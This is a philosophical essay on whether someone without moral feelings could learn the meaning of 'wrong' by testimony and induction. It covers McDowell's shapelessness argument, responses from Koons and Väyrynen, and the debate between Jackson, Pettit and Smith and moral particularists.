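# Learning what "wrong" means without moral feeling: testimony, observation and induction

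## The question and the distinctions it needs

The detached learner is an imagined person who learns moral words without having any moral feelings. She hears people call thefts, lies and broken promises "wrong", sees them scold thieves and avoid liars, and listens to the reasons they give. She feels no guilt when she does such things and no anger when others do them, and she has no preference about whether people steal. But she observes closely and generalises about when people use the word.

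Philosophers disagree about how much the detached learner could learn in this way. Their disagreement belongs to metaethics, which studies what moral words mean and what kind of state of mind a moral judgment is. It dates back to the eighteenth century. As Eggers (2022) recounts in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, rationalists such as Clarke and Price likened moral thinking to seeing or to arithmetic, while Hutcheson, Hume and Smith took moral judgments to consist of feelings or desires. If the rationalists were right, the learner would seem to be no worse placed than anyone else who perceives and reasons well, but if Hume was right, she lacks the feelings or desires that make up moral judgments.

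### Prediction, meaning and judgment

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) imagined that he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. He thought it plainly right to break it. Suppose Anna breaks such a promise to save a stranger's life. How will the detached learner, who has heard people call broken promises wrong on a hundred occasions, judge what Anna did?

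One question is whether she can predict what others will say. The crude rule that people call broken promises wrong gives the wrong prediction here. If she has also watched people excuse a doctor who missed a dinner for an emergency, she may infer that they forgive a broken promise when enough is at stake, and predict that nobody will blame Anna. So far she needs only data, but Ross's discussion shows how much, because two quite different rules fit the verdict on Anna. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall thought that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Ross thought that there are several separate duties, among them keeping promises and relieving distress, and that relieving distress was the weightier one in this case. The two views disagree when Anna could do exactly as much good by keeping her promise as by helping someone to whom she had promised nothing. Ross would then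 keep the promise without hesitation, but the rival view gives no ground for calling that a duty. A learner who has seen only emergencies cannot tell which of these rules her neighbours follow. Ross also denied that any formula fixes the weights. He wrote that people study the situation until they form a considered opinion, which is never more than an opinion. If her neighbours judge this way, she has to predict how they will weigh the duties, even though they cannot spell out for her how they do it.

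Suppose someone without moral feeling learns to apply the word "wrong" without ever making a mistake. We can still ask whether her word means what her neighbours' word means, and whether it refers to the same thing. When she says "What Anna did was not wrong", her neighbours agree. But they are talking about Anna, while she may be talking about them, meaning only that people here will not blame Anna.

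Another question, about judgment and knowledge, is whether the learner has any view of her own that Anna acted rightly, and whether she knows that Anna did. Suppose the town changes its mind overnight and begins to condemn Anna. If the learner changes her statement at once, without considering that the town might be mistaken, it is hard to credit her with a moral judgment on either day, even though her predictions were perfect throughout. She might instead keep her verdict, pointing out that a life matters more than a cup of coffee and that nothing about the life or the coffee has changed. Much of the dispute is over whether someone without moral feeling could come to do that, or could only imitate people who do.

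The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a similar line for rules in general. In an example from Pomona College's *Hart's Criticisms of Austin and the Realists*, a driver takes the external point of view when she reasons that people who ignore stop signs are often punished and that she does not want to be. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a more extreme outsider, who has learned to see a red light as a sign that people will stop. An insider treats the rule as a reason to stop. The detached learner starts out as the extreme outsider, but Hart's contrast does not settle whether she must remain one, because a person could perhaps treat a rule as a reason without feeling anything when somebody runs the light.

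### What she learns from, and what she learns

Her two sources are induction and testimony. Induction is reasoning from cases she has observed to cases she has not. Testimony is what other people tell her, whether a verdict on one act, a general rule or a reason. Testimony can help where induction cannot. Koons (2001), in *Emotions and Incommensurable Moral Concepts*, imagines Martians with a moral concept that humans cannot follow. Now and then a human does something that makes every Martian nearby run away screaming and kill themselves. Humans can find no pattern in these acts, so they cannot use induction to predict which acts will have this effect. Koons argues that a human who hears a warning from a Martian ought still to heed it, so someone can learn from testimony that a word applies in a case she could never have predicted. He also describes a limit to deference. If a Martian tells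 a human that she must kill her mother, she will object that this would be cruel, and she cannot simply take the Martian's word. The detached learner, at least at first, has no objections of her own to weigh against what she is told.

She is trying to learn, in part, the extension of "wrong", meaning all the acts to which the word correctly applies. This is different from the set of acts that people call wrong. If the neighbours do not know about the accident, they will say that Anna did wrong in leaving her friend waiting. A learner who knows how little they know will correctly predict this verdict, even though the verdict may be false. Someone who aims only to predict what her neighbours will say therefore has to learn their mistakes too.

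Some evaluative words are easier than others for a learner without moral feelings. Philosophers call "wrong", "bad" and "right" thin terms, because they evaluate an act but provide little description of it. Thick terms, such as "cruel", "selfish" and "rude", both evaluate and describe. *Thick Ethical Concepts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that a bad act counts as selfish only if the agent gives herself some degree of priority over others. A learner can look for that priority even if she has no feelings about selfishness. "Wrong" covers theft, lying and promise-breaking, which have no such obvious feature in common. But many thick terms belong to a particular culture. A learner unfamiliar with the sexual morality behind "chaste" would have to learn a good deal about that morality before she could understand the word.

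Someone can know a concept's extension without having the concept. Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, treats concepts as parts of thoughts, and counts two concepts as different if replacing one with the other can make an uninformative thought informative. Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are both the planet Venus, but a person can believe that Hesperus is bright without believing that Phosphorus is. Sinclair's moral example is a pair of descriptions that pick out the same man, "German Chancellor from 1933 to 1945" and "most evil individual of the 20th century". Even if "what people here call wrong" and "wrong" covered exactly the same acts, someone could still learn something from being told that what people here call wrong really is wrong. By Sinclair's test they are therefore different concepts, and a detached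 learner could have the first without the second.

On the theory that Sinclair defends, people possess a concept when they have mastered its role in thinking, which means at least a general readiness to follow that role. To have the concept of grass, for example, a person must be generally ready to infer that grass is a plant. To have the concept of evil, a person must be ready to infer that evil is not good and also, "perhaps", to disapprove of evil. The detached learner can make the inference, so whether they can have the concept depends on whether disapproval is also required.

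If disapproval is part of the concept, her remark about Anna can only be a report that others do not consider the act wrong. A first-person moral judgment is the speaker's own verdict, whereas in what philosophers call an inverted-commas use, "wrong" means only "what people call wrong". We cannot tell from the words alone which one a speaker intends. A better sign is what she treats as a reason to take them back. Jones (2006), in *Metaethics and emotions research*, argues that genuine moral judgments must respond to reasons, so competent speakers would withdraw a verdict on learning that hypnotically induced disgust fully explained it. This condition does not obviously exclude a person who feels nothing, though it counts against one who feels strongly and cannot be argued with.

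### Acquiring a concept, keeping it and using it

The detached learner lacks moral sentiments as well as moral emotions. An emotion is a passing episode, while a sentiment is a standing disposition to feel certain emotions towards a kind of thing. On the account in Prinz (2007), *Is morality innate*, a moral sentiment disposes people to blame themselves for a kind of action and to blame others who do it. A man who says that tax fraud is wrong may feel nothing at that moment and still have the sentiment, since he would feel guilty if he cheated.

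The claim that moral concepts need emotion may mean that nobody could acquire the concept of wrong without having had moral feelings, that nobody could keep the concept after losing them, or that nobody can use it on a given occasion unless some emotion or sentiment is at work then. If someone learned the word in the ordinary way, later lost her feelings, and still went on making moral judgments, that would refute the second and third claims but not the first. The detached learner has never had the feelings, so if she acquired and used the concept, that would refute all three. If she failed, that would not show that people who already have the concept need feelings to go on using it.

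It is plausible that people can lose concepts. Koons mentions stroke patients with damage to the left parietal lobe who confuse left and right or cannot do the simplest sums, and he takes them to have lost the concepts (though a patient might keep the concept of left and lose only the skill of applying it). For moral concepts, the closest comparison is between people who damage the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, as adults and those who damage it in infancy. According to Eggers, people injured as adults still know social and moral rules that those injured early seem never to learn. However, the early-onset study had only two patients, and both also had trouble with planning and reasoning, so their emotional deficits may not explain why they failed to learn the rules.

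Emotion might also be useful simply as a source of information. Eggers points out that applying norms against harm requires some understanding of what will hurt other people, and that people with severe emotional impairments may misapply those norms simply because they lack this understanding. Any rationalist could accept this. The detached learner could gain some of the missing understanding by asking people what hurts them or by watching their faces.

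### Why ordinary learning does not settle the matter

Children learn moral words and moral feelings together, so it is hard to tell from them whether the words can be learned without the feelings. Hanfling (2003), in *Learning about right and wrong*, argues that nobody teaches a child the difference between right and wrong. The child necessarily picks it up in learning its native language, and the parents have no choice about it. In learning what "steal" means, for example, the child learns that stealing is wrong. It also develops the appropriate feelings and attitudes, through what Hanfling calls a kind of conditioning. He also thinks that the concept of a reason has moral content, and that children who learn what counts as a good reason learn that altruistic reasons count, just as self-interested ones do.

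If ordinary children learn what moral words mean while also having moral feelings, observing them won't show whether the feelings are necessary for the learning. A child who hears "That's stealing!" in an angry voice learns how the word is used and feels ashamed at the same time. The detached learner hears the same words but doesn't feel the shame.

If Hanfling's claim about language is right, a learner without moral feeling who learns to say "steal" either learns that stealing is wrong, despite feeling nothing, or has not properly learned the word. There may be a third possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes people who find the word "lewd" objectionable. They can recognize an overt sexual display but refuse to condemn it for being one. The detached learner might similarly know what speakers condemn when they say "steal" without condemning it herself. The parallel is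 imperfect, since people who object to "lewd" usually do so because of other values they hold, and she has no values on which to base an objection.

### The main positions

John McDowell held that an outsider who made no attempt to understand a community's concerns could not predict how its members would apply their evaluative words to new cases. Others think she could learn to use such a word from enough examples, as people learn many words that nobody can define. Prinz holds that moral judgments consist in emotional responses, while rationalists such as May (2018), in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, hold that emotions are not integral to moral judgment independently of reasoning. Motivational internalists hold that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation with it, at least under normal conditions. Externalists deny this, and so allow for an amoralist who judges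 that an act is wrong and does not care. Moral realists take "wrong" to refer to a property that acts really have, which leaves open whether the outsider's word could refer to it too. Sinclair argues that ties to motivating states are part of what makes a concept moral, and that moral concepts so understood do not refer to robust properties in the world. On testimony, some philosophers hold that a reliable speaker can pass on the knowledge that an act is wrong much as she can pass on the time of a train. Others hold that a hearer who believes this only on her word, without grasping why the act is wrong, lacks something that moral knowledge or moral judgment requires.

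## The view that an outsider could not follow the word

In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), John McDowell argued that someone who stood wholly outside a community's moral concerns could not learn to apply its moral words to new cases. His opponents were non-cognitivists, who hold that moral statements mainly express attitudes such as approval and do not state beliefs. On the version he addressed, a speaker who calls an act cruel does two separable things. She notices a feature that the act has whatever anyone feels about it, and she responds to that feature with disapproval. McDowell called the attempt to separate the two the "disentangling manoeuvre". He reasoned that if it always worked, an observer could pick out the feature without sharing the disapproval and predict how people would use the word. The detached learner starts in that observer's position, and McDowell doubted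 that anyone in it could succeed.

### From a list of cases to the next case

A natural description, for the purposes of this argument, is one that uses no evaluative words. The reasoning has four steps.

1. Two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some natural respect. If one slap is cruel and another is not, something else about them must differ too, such as the force of the blow or the reason for it. Philosophers call this relation supervenience.
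2. It does not follow that all cruel acts share a natural feature that other acts lack. There must be some natural difference between any cruel act and any act that is not cruel, but it may be a different difference each time.
3. A list of cruel acts in natural terms, however long, may therefore fail to show a reader how to continue it.
4. Someone who has only the list, and who does not even try to make sense of the community's concern with the acts on it, may therefore be unable to tell whether the word applies to the next act.

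A word is shapeless if the things it applies to share no pattern that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms. The term comes from Simon Blackburn's *Reply* (1981) to McDowell. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes two examples that philosophers have used to make the idea plausible. Margaret Little points out that a person can be cruel by kicking a dog, making fun of somebody who is easily hurt or leaving a friend off the guest list for a party, while a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not being cruel. Simon Kirchin imagines an adult who refuses to share chocolate with a small child who badly wants it. The refusal may be cruel, or it may be kind if the adult is worried about the child's teeth, but sharing may still be kinder if somebody has just hurt the child's feelings. A learner whose rule was "refusing sweets to an unhappy child is cruel" would have to revise it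 as each detail was added, and nothing suggests that the revisions would ever stop.

These examples show that short rules fail. It is harder to show that every rule fails, and McDowell did not claim to have done so. He used "may" in his steps, and Väyrynen notes that he claimed only to be removing a prejudice in favour of a common natural feature. Väyrynen found no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. The strongest conclusion he found anyone openly defending was Kirchin's, that evaluative words are shapeless for all we know. Kirchin judged the disentangling argument inconclusive in a later book, *Thick Evaluation*, according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. One reason to doubt the argument is that a patient outsider could in principle record even ten thousand ways of being kind. The argument therefore needs the ways of being kind to be endless, or at least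 too many for anyone to record. As it stands, it shows only that the detached learner has no assurance of success.

McDowell had another reason for doubt, which he took from Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, explains it with a pupil called Jones, who has correctly added many pairs of numbers, all of them below 57. His answers fit addition, but they also fit a strange rule, modelled on one of Saul Kripke's, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 7 otherwise. When his teacher asks for 67 plus 92, Jones may answer 7 and insist that he is going on as before. Telling him to continue in the same way does not help, because he has misunderstood what counts as the same way. Croom agrees with McDowell that speakers use a word alike because training in a shared practice gives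 them similar reactions to new cases, not because each has a rule in their head. On this view, an outsider without that training lacks a sense of which acts the word fits.

But a person without moral feelings can learn to add. Pupils learning arithmetic come to share the reaction that 159 is the natural answer, and this reaction is not an emotion. The comparison therefore suggests that the detached learner must come to find the same continuations natural as her neighbours do, but it does not settle whether she needs their feelings for that. McDowell's account of rules is also in dispute. He wanted to avoid saying either that our reactions make an answer correct or that reality fixes the answer with no contribution from us. Dodd (2023), in *'Rails Invisibly Laid to Infinity'*, argues that McDowell did not find a middle way and still gave our reactions too large a role.

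### Understanding a concern without sharing it

McDowell did not require the outsider to feel what the community feels. He said of someone who does not share a community's admiration for a virtue that "there need be no difficulty about that". But he doubted that she could predict when they would use the word "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". His argument is therefore aimed at an observer who only records acts and verdicts, not at one who asks her neighbours what they see in brave acts and tries to follow the answer.

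In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams described an inquisitive observer, such as an anthropologist, who lives among people with an unfamiliar thick term. She learns to anticipate how they will use it, though she does not share their values and would never use the word in her own voice. Williams thought that she could do this only by grasping in imagination what they use the word for.

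In an example that Koons repeats, Gopal Sreenivasan invents the word "plonk" for an imaginary tribe that takes fierce pride in itself because its members believe they are inherently superior to everyone else. Part of the word's meaning is that the interests of anyone who is plonk count for no more than an animal's, and calling someone plonk partly expresses the tribe's pride. To master the word, an outsider has to know what part pride plays in the practice, including what the tribe counts as an expression of pride and what it counts as a source of it. She does not have to feel the pride or believe the tribe is superior, and she may well think that nobody is plonk.

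Koons uses the example against Donald Davidson, who held that we can interpret foreign speakers only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true by our own standards. The outsider understands sentences about who is plonk but rejects every one of them. Koons thinks she could come to understand them by becoming fluent or through a long explanation, such as the one the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard gave for the Zande word *mangu*. (It means both a witchcraft substance in certain people's bodies, which an autopsy can reveal, and an emanation from that substance that injures health and property.) Koons did not aim the example at McDowell, but it fits his view fairly well. The outsider can follow "plonk" because she understands the tribe's pride, and if she had recorded only who was plonk and who was not, she would have missed what connects the cases.

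J. E. J. Altham suggested that an outsider who has grasped a thick term by imagining its users' perspective could then introduce a neutral word for the same acts, which may seem to support the non-cognitivist. Croom replies that she would still have to draw on that perspective whenever she applied the neutral word to a new case. He adds that someone can see that an act calls for some evaluation (the term's evaluative point) without settling whether the evaluation should be favourable (its evaluative direction), and he thinks that only the point is necessary for mastery. For example, someone brought up to admire determination in a fight could later come to deplore it and still recognise the same acts.

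Croom's reply gives a convincing account of how the outsider would apply her neutral word. But it does not show that she has to evaluate anything herself, since she could work out how the tribe would see each new case, much as an actor works out how a character would see things.

The detached learner is worse placed than Williams's anthropologist in one respect, because she has no moral concern of her own to start from. The anthropologist has values at home, and somebody learning "plonk" has presumably been proud of something, so each can imagine an unfamiliar concern by starting from a familiar one. The learner can still find out what her neighbours care about, which losses upset them most, what they hope to prevent by blaming one another, and which excuses they accept. McDowell described the task as comprehending the community's perspective, which could mean knowing all this or seeing for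 oneself why cruelty deserves anger. Nothing in his argument rules out her doing the first, but she may be unable to do the second.

### Whether the missing ingredient is feeling

Non-cognitivists such as Blackburn can accept that evaluative words are shapeless. They can say that people group things under such a word because they share a reaction to them. People laugh at puns, pratfalls and pompous speeches, and nobody expects all funny things to have anything in common except that people find them funny. We do not conclude that funniness must be a further feature of the world that we detect when we laugh. The acts that people disapprove of could likewise have nothing else in common.

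This defence may rescue non-cognitivism, but it does little to help the detached learner. If her neighbours' disapproval determines which acts count as cruel, she cannot sort acts as they do, because she does not feel that disapproval. She would have to predict it by other means, as someone with no sense of humour might learn which jokes other people will find funny.

Koons offers the outsider more. He accepts that evaluative words are shapeless but denies that this shows anything about emotion. If nobody can state in natural terms what cruel acts have in common, then anyone who goes on applying "cruel" must use the concept of cruelty itself. He argues that it would take a separate argument to show that having the concept requires any particular emotional nature. He compares the word "belief". Endlessly many different machines could presumably have beliefs, and their physical states might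 have nothing in common except that they were beliefs. "Belief" would then be shapeless in physical terms, yet we need no special emotion to apply it.

One could object that everyone who uses the word "belief" has beliefs, whereas the detached learner has never had a moral feeling. The parallel therefore cannot show that people can master a word for responses they have never had. But Koons needs it only to show that a word can be shapeless even if people can use it without emotion, and it does show that.

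He also gives the example of Robert Harris, a thrill killer who, as Koons describes him, knew that what he was doing was wrong and did not care. Koons concludes that Harris could apply moral concepts without sharing moral concerns. The case is weaker than it looks. Murder is about the easiest act to classify as wrong, and a person could get it right from memory, whereas McDowell was asking about new cases. Nor does Koons claim that Harris had learned the word without ever having had moral feelings, as the detached learner must. (How well people diagnosed with psychopathy judge harder cases is an empirical matter.)

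Koons gets further support from Michael Stocker, who thought that successful confidence tricksters and interrogators can have evaluative knowledge without the matching emotions. Stocker cites a psychopath whose sensitive awareness of a prison psychologist enabled him to manipulate the man. People like these can apparently deal with new situations. But they do it by paying close attention to what matters to other people, so they have more than begun trying to make sense of those people's concerns, and McDowell's argument is compatible with such people.

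Koons's objection has less force against McDowell's actual argument than he supposes, because it addresses a stronger claim. He takes McDowell to hold that a creature must share our emotional nature in order to follow our moral concepts. But in the passage Koons quotes as evidence, McDowell remarks that sharing the admiration is unnecessary. Koons's own conclusion, that we need the moral concept in order to apply it, is also close to McDowell's remark that we may have to understand a term to see why just those things belong together under it.

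Koons might defend his reading by pointing to McDowell's wider aims. McDowell also rejected the strict separation of intellect from passion that he found in Hume's followers, and a philosopher who rejects it may well think that nobody can make sense of admiration by intellect alone. If McDowell did think so, Koons is right that shapelessness doesn't support the idea. A learner without feelings may still fail to understand her neighbours' concern, but an account of what understanding a concern involves would have to explain why. Koons agrees with McDowell that someone who lacked the key emotions would not be a moral agent, and maintains only that she could follow and apply the words.

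### Shapelessness outside ethics

Väyrynen goes further than Koons and argues that shapelessness has no special connection with evaluation. He begins with the evidence philosophers offer for shapelessness, which he follows Kirchin in calling outrunning. The idea is that a word's use can go beyond any description an outsider can give without using the word. Even if she knows that people apply the word to three acts and not to three others, and can see what the first three have in common, she may be unable to tell whether it applies to the next three.

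His explanation is that very many words behave like this. Philosophers have struggled to define even "horse" or "red" in other terms. "Painful" is hard to define without using the notion of pain, although Väyrynen thinks it does not evaluate anything. He also takes an example from biology. Anatomists classify structures by their form and their role in development. A structure can keep its role when an experimenter knocks out one of the genes behind it, because other genes have the same function, while removing a small group of cells may badly disrupt development. The anatomists' categories may therefore match no pattern in the underlying genes and molecules. If we cannot say what cruel acts have in common without using "cruel", the reason may likewise be that the word has no equivalent in other terms, whether or not it evaluates anything.

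Väyrynen concludes that outrunning could establish at most that we cannot reduce cruelty to something else. A non-cognitivist could accept that, and so could a philosopher who thinks that cruelty is a natural property. He considers the objection that McDowell would welcome the comparison, since McDowell held that even arithmetic makes sense only from within a practice. Väyrynen answers that philosophers who want to use shapelessness against non-cognitivism would then have to accept the same view about every other subject where shapelessness occurs, and most show no sign of wanting to.

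The biological example is the most useful one for the case of the detached learner. A student of anatomy learns to recognise structures that no molecular description unites by looking at many specimens, listening to her teachers and finding out what the categories are for. No one supposes that she also needs a special feeling about limbs. If shapelessness doesn't stop her, shapelessness alone can't stop the detached learner. Moral words might still require feeling for some other reason, but the argument from shapelessness can't establish that, because it applies equally to limbs.

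Väyrynen also doubts that evaluative words are as shapeless as the examples suggest, because what they apply to often depends on the context. No single age makes something old, since an old bumblebee is younger than a young redwood. But once we know we are talking about bees, the word is easy to apply. He treats "selfish" the same way. Roughly, a selfish person prefers her own happiness to some greater amount of happiness for others, and how much greater it must be depends on the context. Once that amount is fixed, all selfish choices have something in common that an outsider can understand without the word. For example, she can see that a man has chosen some happiness for himself over ten units more for other people, even if she has no idea of selfishness.

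Words that depend on several qualities at once are harder, but Väyrynen thinks they may work similarly. A department that is hiring may want clarity and originality in a philosopher more than rigour and care. Somebody who knew those priorities would have a decent chance of predicting whom it will call a good philosopher. She would first have to discover them, though, and Väyrynen admits that people argue about the right standard and that some contexts do not fix one. The suggestion helps the learner only where her neighbours have settled on a standard and apply it consistently enough for her to work it out.

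### From "cruel" to "wrong"

Most examples in this debate involve thick terms, and McDowell's own example was a virtue. But Väyrynen reads him as making a claim about evaluative words in general, including thin ones such as "wrong". The early steps of the argument seem to apply to "wrong" too, since theft, lying and breaking promises appear to have even less in common than the various ways of being cruel.

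Whether "wrong" is shapeless, however, depends on which acts are wrong. Suppose that acts are wrong if and only if they produce less pleasure than the agent could have produced. Then all wrong acts share a feature that we can describe without evaluating anything, so "wrong" has a natural shape. Väyrynen makes the same observation about goodness. Someone who thinks that all and only good things increase utility, in a non-evaluative sense of "utility", must accept that goodness has such a shape, even if she denies that goodness and utility are the same property. Anyone who argues from the shapelessness of "wrong" has therefore already rejected some well-known moral theories. If the theory about pleasure were true, the detached learner could in principle learn the extension of "wrong" by measuring pleasure. She would still be bad at predicting which acts her neighbours call wrong, because they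 do not use the word that way.

The last step of the argument also changes when the word is thin. An outsider who wants to follow "cruel" knows roughly what she has to understand, since people who use the word are worried about suffering and about those who inflict or ignore it. People who use "wrong" have no single worry of that kind. They apply it to acts that hurt someone, and also to unfair or disloyal acts that hurt nobody. The learner would have to understand most of what her neighbours care about before she could expect to follow the word.

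The learner could try to learn "wrong" through the thick terms, first recognising what is cruel, dishonest or unfair and then predicting that people will call such acts wrong. This would work in many ordinary cases, but it would not be enough for Anna's broken promise. The learner may know that breaking it was unreliable and that helping the stranger was kind, but she cannot work out from those words which consideration her neighbours will put first.

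Speakers who understand "wrong" equally well can also disagree about what is wrong. Blackburn wrote that "bad people moralize badly, but need not be confused". A man who sees nothing wrong in eating meat and a vegetarian who condemns it can understand each other. If someone called plainly kind acts "cruel", we would soon wonder whether she knew the word, but we allow much more error and dissent in the use of "wrong" before we question a speaker's understanding. When the detached learner's use of "wrong" differs from her neighbours', they cannot tell from that alone whether she has failed to follow the word or disagrees with them about what is wrong.

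## The view that the word can be learned from examples

Everyone who uses the word "wrong" learned it from a limited number of cases and applies it to acts their teachers never mentioned. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that nobody could do this with a moral word unless the acts it applies to shared a pattern in features we can describe without moral words. If they are right, moral words are not shapeless, and there is a pattern for the detached learner to find.

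Their opponents were moral particularists, who deny that morality depends on principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, rejects strict rules such as "never lie" and also denies that lying must always count against an act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of a game of bluff, in which the fact that a move involves lying may even count in its favour, because lying makes the game more fun.

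### From competence to a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith begin with a case like Anna's. We hear that somebody broke a promise and conclude that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. When we learn that many more people died because she broke it, we return to our original verdict. Our verdict has changed twice, although nobody has told us anything in moral terms.

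Moral verdicts therefore depend on natural facts, but this does not give the learner a pattern. Suppose we could write complete natural descriptions of acts and their circumstances, D1, D2, D3 and so on. Acts that match in every natural respect cannot differ morally, so each description goes with a single verdict. We could then combine the descriptions of all the right acts into one statement: an act is right if it fits D1 or D4 or D7, and so on, perhaps without end. This statement would be true even if right acts had nothing interesting in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), both sides of that debate generally agree that it would not count as a moral principle, partly because it would contain so much irrelevant detail and explain nothing.

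Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore add that nobody can learn an endless list item by item, because people have finite minds and meet finitely many cases. But people are competent with the word "right" and can classify new cases. The three philosophers conclude that right acts must share something finite, which people grasp when they learn the word.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith do not claim that anybody can state what wrong acts have in common. Tsu (2012) explains their view in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* with Wittgenstein's example of games, which seem to have no single feature in common. Suppose there are only four games, and the first two share a feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3. No feature belongs to all four, but each game has F1 or F2 or F3. Jackson, Pettit and Smith count this as a "disjunctive commonality".

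Such commonalities can be trivial, since any four objects share the feature of being one of those four. Tsu grants that the three philosophers mean a list of features rather than a list of items. With a list of the features that make acts wrong, the detached learner may be able to judge acts that nobody has yet committed, which she could not do with only a list of wrong acts.

The three also appeal to what they regard as a platitude, that we apply words to things because of how those things are. If right acts had no natural feature in common, they argue, we would be applying one word to a disordered collection of acts. Ordinary moral argument seems to support them. Someone who defends abortion has to explain why she opposes infanticide, and someone who condemns contraception as unnatural has to explain why he does not condemn spectacles. The detached learner can learn from such arguments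 which natural differences her neighbours will accept as grounds for a different verdict.

### Moral functionalism

Jackson's own theory of moral words, moral functionalism, gives the learner more than examples to work with. He developed it partly with Pettit and set it out in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). It holds that a moral word gets its meaning from its place in a network of commonplaces. Some commonplaces connect natural facts with verdicts, for instance that intentional killing is normally wrong. Others connect moral words with one another, for instance that brave people are more likely than cowards to do what is right. Others connect moral judgments with motives, for instance that a person who judges an act right normally has some desire to do it.

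Jackson took from David Lewis a method for turning such a network into a definition. He joins all the commonplaces into one long sentence, T(right, wrong, fair, ...), and replaces each moral word with a variable, which gives T(x₁, x₂, x₃, ...), a sentence with no moral words. An act is then wrong if and only if there are properties x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on that make the sentence true, and the act has x₂. The method assumes that only one set of properties fits. Similarly, someone who finds an unfamiliar chess set can work out which piece is the rook by watching how the pieces move and which ones castle together.

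Jackson meant the commonplaces that people would accept after criticising and revising their moral opinions as far as they could, rather than the ones they accept today. He called this mature folk morality. A whole town can therefore be mistaken. The learner's task is also harder, because she can observe only what people think now and has to estimate what they would think after that revision.

She can surely learn the commonplaces about motive as descriptions of other people. She has noticed that people who call theft wrong mostly do not steal, and that they hesitate when tempted. Someone who has never craved a cigarette can likewise know that nicotine is addictive and what smokers will do to get it. Her own indifference does not contradict what she has learned, because the commonplace is about what normally happens and she can regard herself as an exception.

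She may have more trouble with commonplaces that mention guilt or indignation. She can describe guilt by its causes and effects, as a state that tends to follow what a person regards as his own wrongdoing and that leads him to confess or make amends. That may be enough for her to know what guilt is, but if she must also have felt guilty at some time, she does not fully understand some of the commonplaces she can repeat.

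A learner may understand all the commonplaces and still not conform to them. Moral functionalism, as a theory of what "wrong" stands for, requires the commonplaces about motive to be true of people in general, and a person can know this without being moved herself. Sinclair's account of concepts is more demanding, because it holds that having a concept requires a general readiness to follow its role. If that role includes being moved, the learner cannot acquire the concept by description alone.

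Smith doubted that a network of commonplaces could always single out what a word stands for. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he pointed out that the commonplaces about different colours are so alike that, if we remove all the colour words, we may be unable to tell which colour is which. He suspected that moral words faced the same problem. It might arise with "right" and "wrong", for example, because the fact that nothing can be both remains true if we swap the words. A learner who knew only facts of this sort could not tell the two words apart. Examples of murders and rescues would help, and so would the commonplaces about motive, even as mere descriptions, since people are normally drawn towards what they judge right and away from what they judge wrong.

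### Whether learning needs a shared pattern

Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, accepted that particularists must explain how people acquire moral concepts, but denied that learning them from examples requires similarities that only his opponents could accept. He drew on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory of prototypes, according to which a child learns the word "bird" by picking up typical features such as flying, wings and feathers. The child can still recognise a penguin that cannot fly or a chick without feathers as a bird because it has enough of the other features. Dancy suggested that people learn "right" in the same way from typical right acts. Tsu adds that people in Rosch's experiments took longer to identify a penguin than a robin as a bird, which is hard to explain if they were looking for a feature that all birds share equally.

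The reply may concede more than Dancy wanted. If every bird has enough of the typical features, all birds have that in common. Suppose there are five typical features and any three are enough. We could list all ten combinations of three without using the word "bird". Jackson, Pettit and Smith could accept this as a disjunctive commonality of the kind they had in mind.

A particularist can answer that no fixed list of features will work in morality, because a feature such as lying may count against one act and in favour of another. This is a real obstacle to finding a pattern, but it comes from Dancy's view of reasons, not from prototypes. A list of typical features also does not explain how anyone learns when lying counts in favour of an act rather than against it.

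The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether "right" is enough like "bird" for the comparison to help. "Bird" may be a poor example of a word without a shared pattern. Biologists group birds by common ancestry, which includes penguins and excludes bats, although bats have wings and fly. Someone who went only by typical features would usually apply the word correctly but would sometimes be misled. The detached learner could probably identify ordinary thefts and lies as wrong in this way. Anna's act is more like the penguin, because it was right even though it broke a promise, which is typical of wrong acts.

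Tsu defends particularism more cautiously than Dancy, claiming only that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not refuted it. One of his objections comes from Jay Garfield. If the pattern is simple enough for people to learn, it is strange that nobody has stated it, and if it is enormously complex, we need an explanation of how people learn it. The difficulty of stating a pattern is weak evidence that none exists. People can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical although few can give the rule, and linguists have found it very hard to write down all the rules of any language. But Garfield is entitled to ask how people learn the pattern, and the pattern argument does not explain this.

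Tsu also appeals to John Horty's work on defaults, which are generalisations that we rely on until something defeats them. If we are told that Tweety is a bird, we infer that Tweety flies, but we withdraw the inference when we hear that Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, "Breaking a promise is wrong" could be a default that is defeated when breaking the promise saves a life, and that exception could itself be defeated if many others would die as a result. Tsu argues that Jackson, Pettit and Smith cannot use defaults, because a pattern with exceptions is not common to all the cases. But if the list of exceptions is finite, the default and its exceptions together are just a longer pattern. If the list is endless, the learner needs some understanding of what sort of thing could be an exception.

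Another of Tsu's examples develops McDowell's claim that competent speakers share a way of life. An elderly Chinese man puts on colourful costumes and dances in front of his aged parents. People who know the tradition recognise this as filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such performances, notice what they have in common, and still not know why they count as pious. The pattern he noticed would be the wrong one for predicting what else people will call pious. He would do better if somebody explained that the man is trying to keep his parents from feeling old. Tsu acknowledges that this is compatible with an underlying pattern in pious acts.

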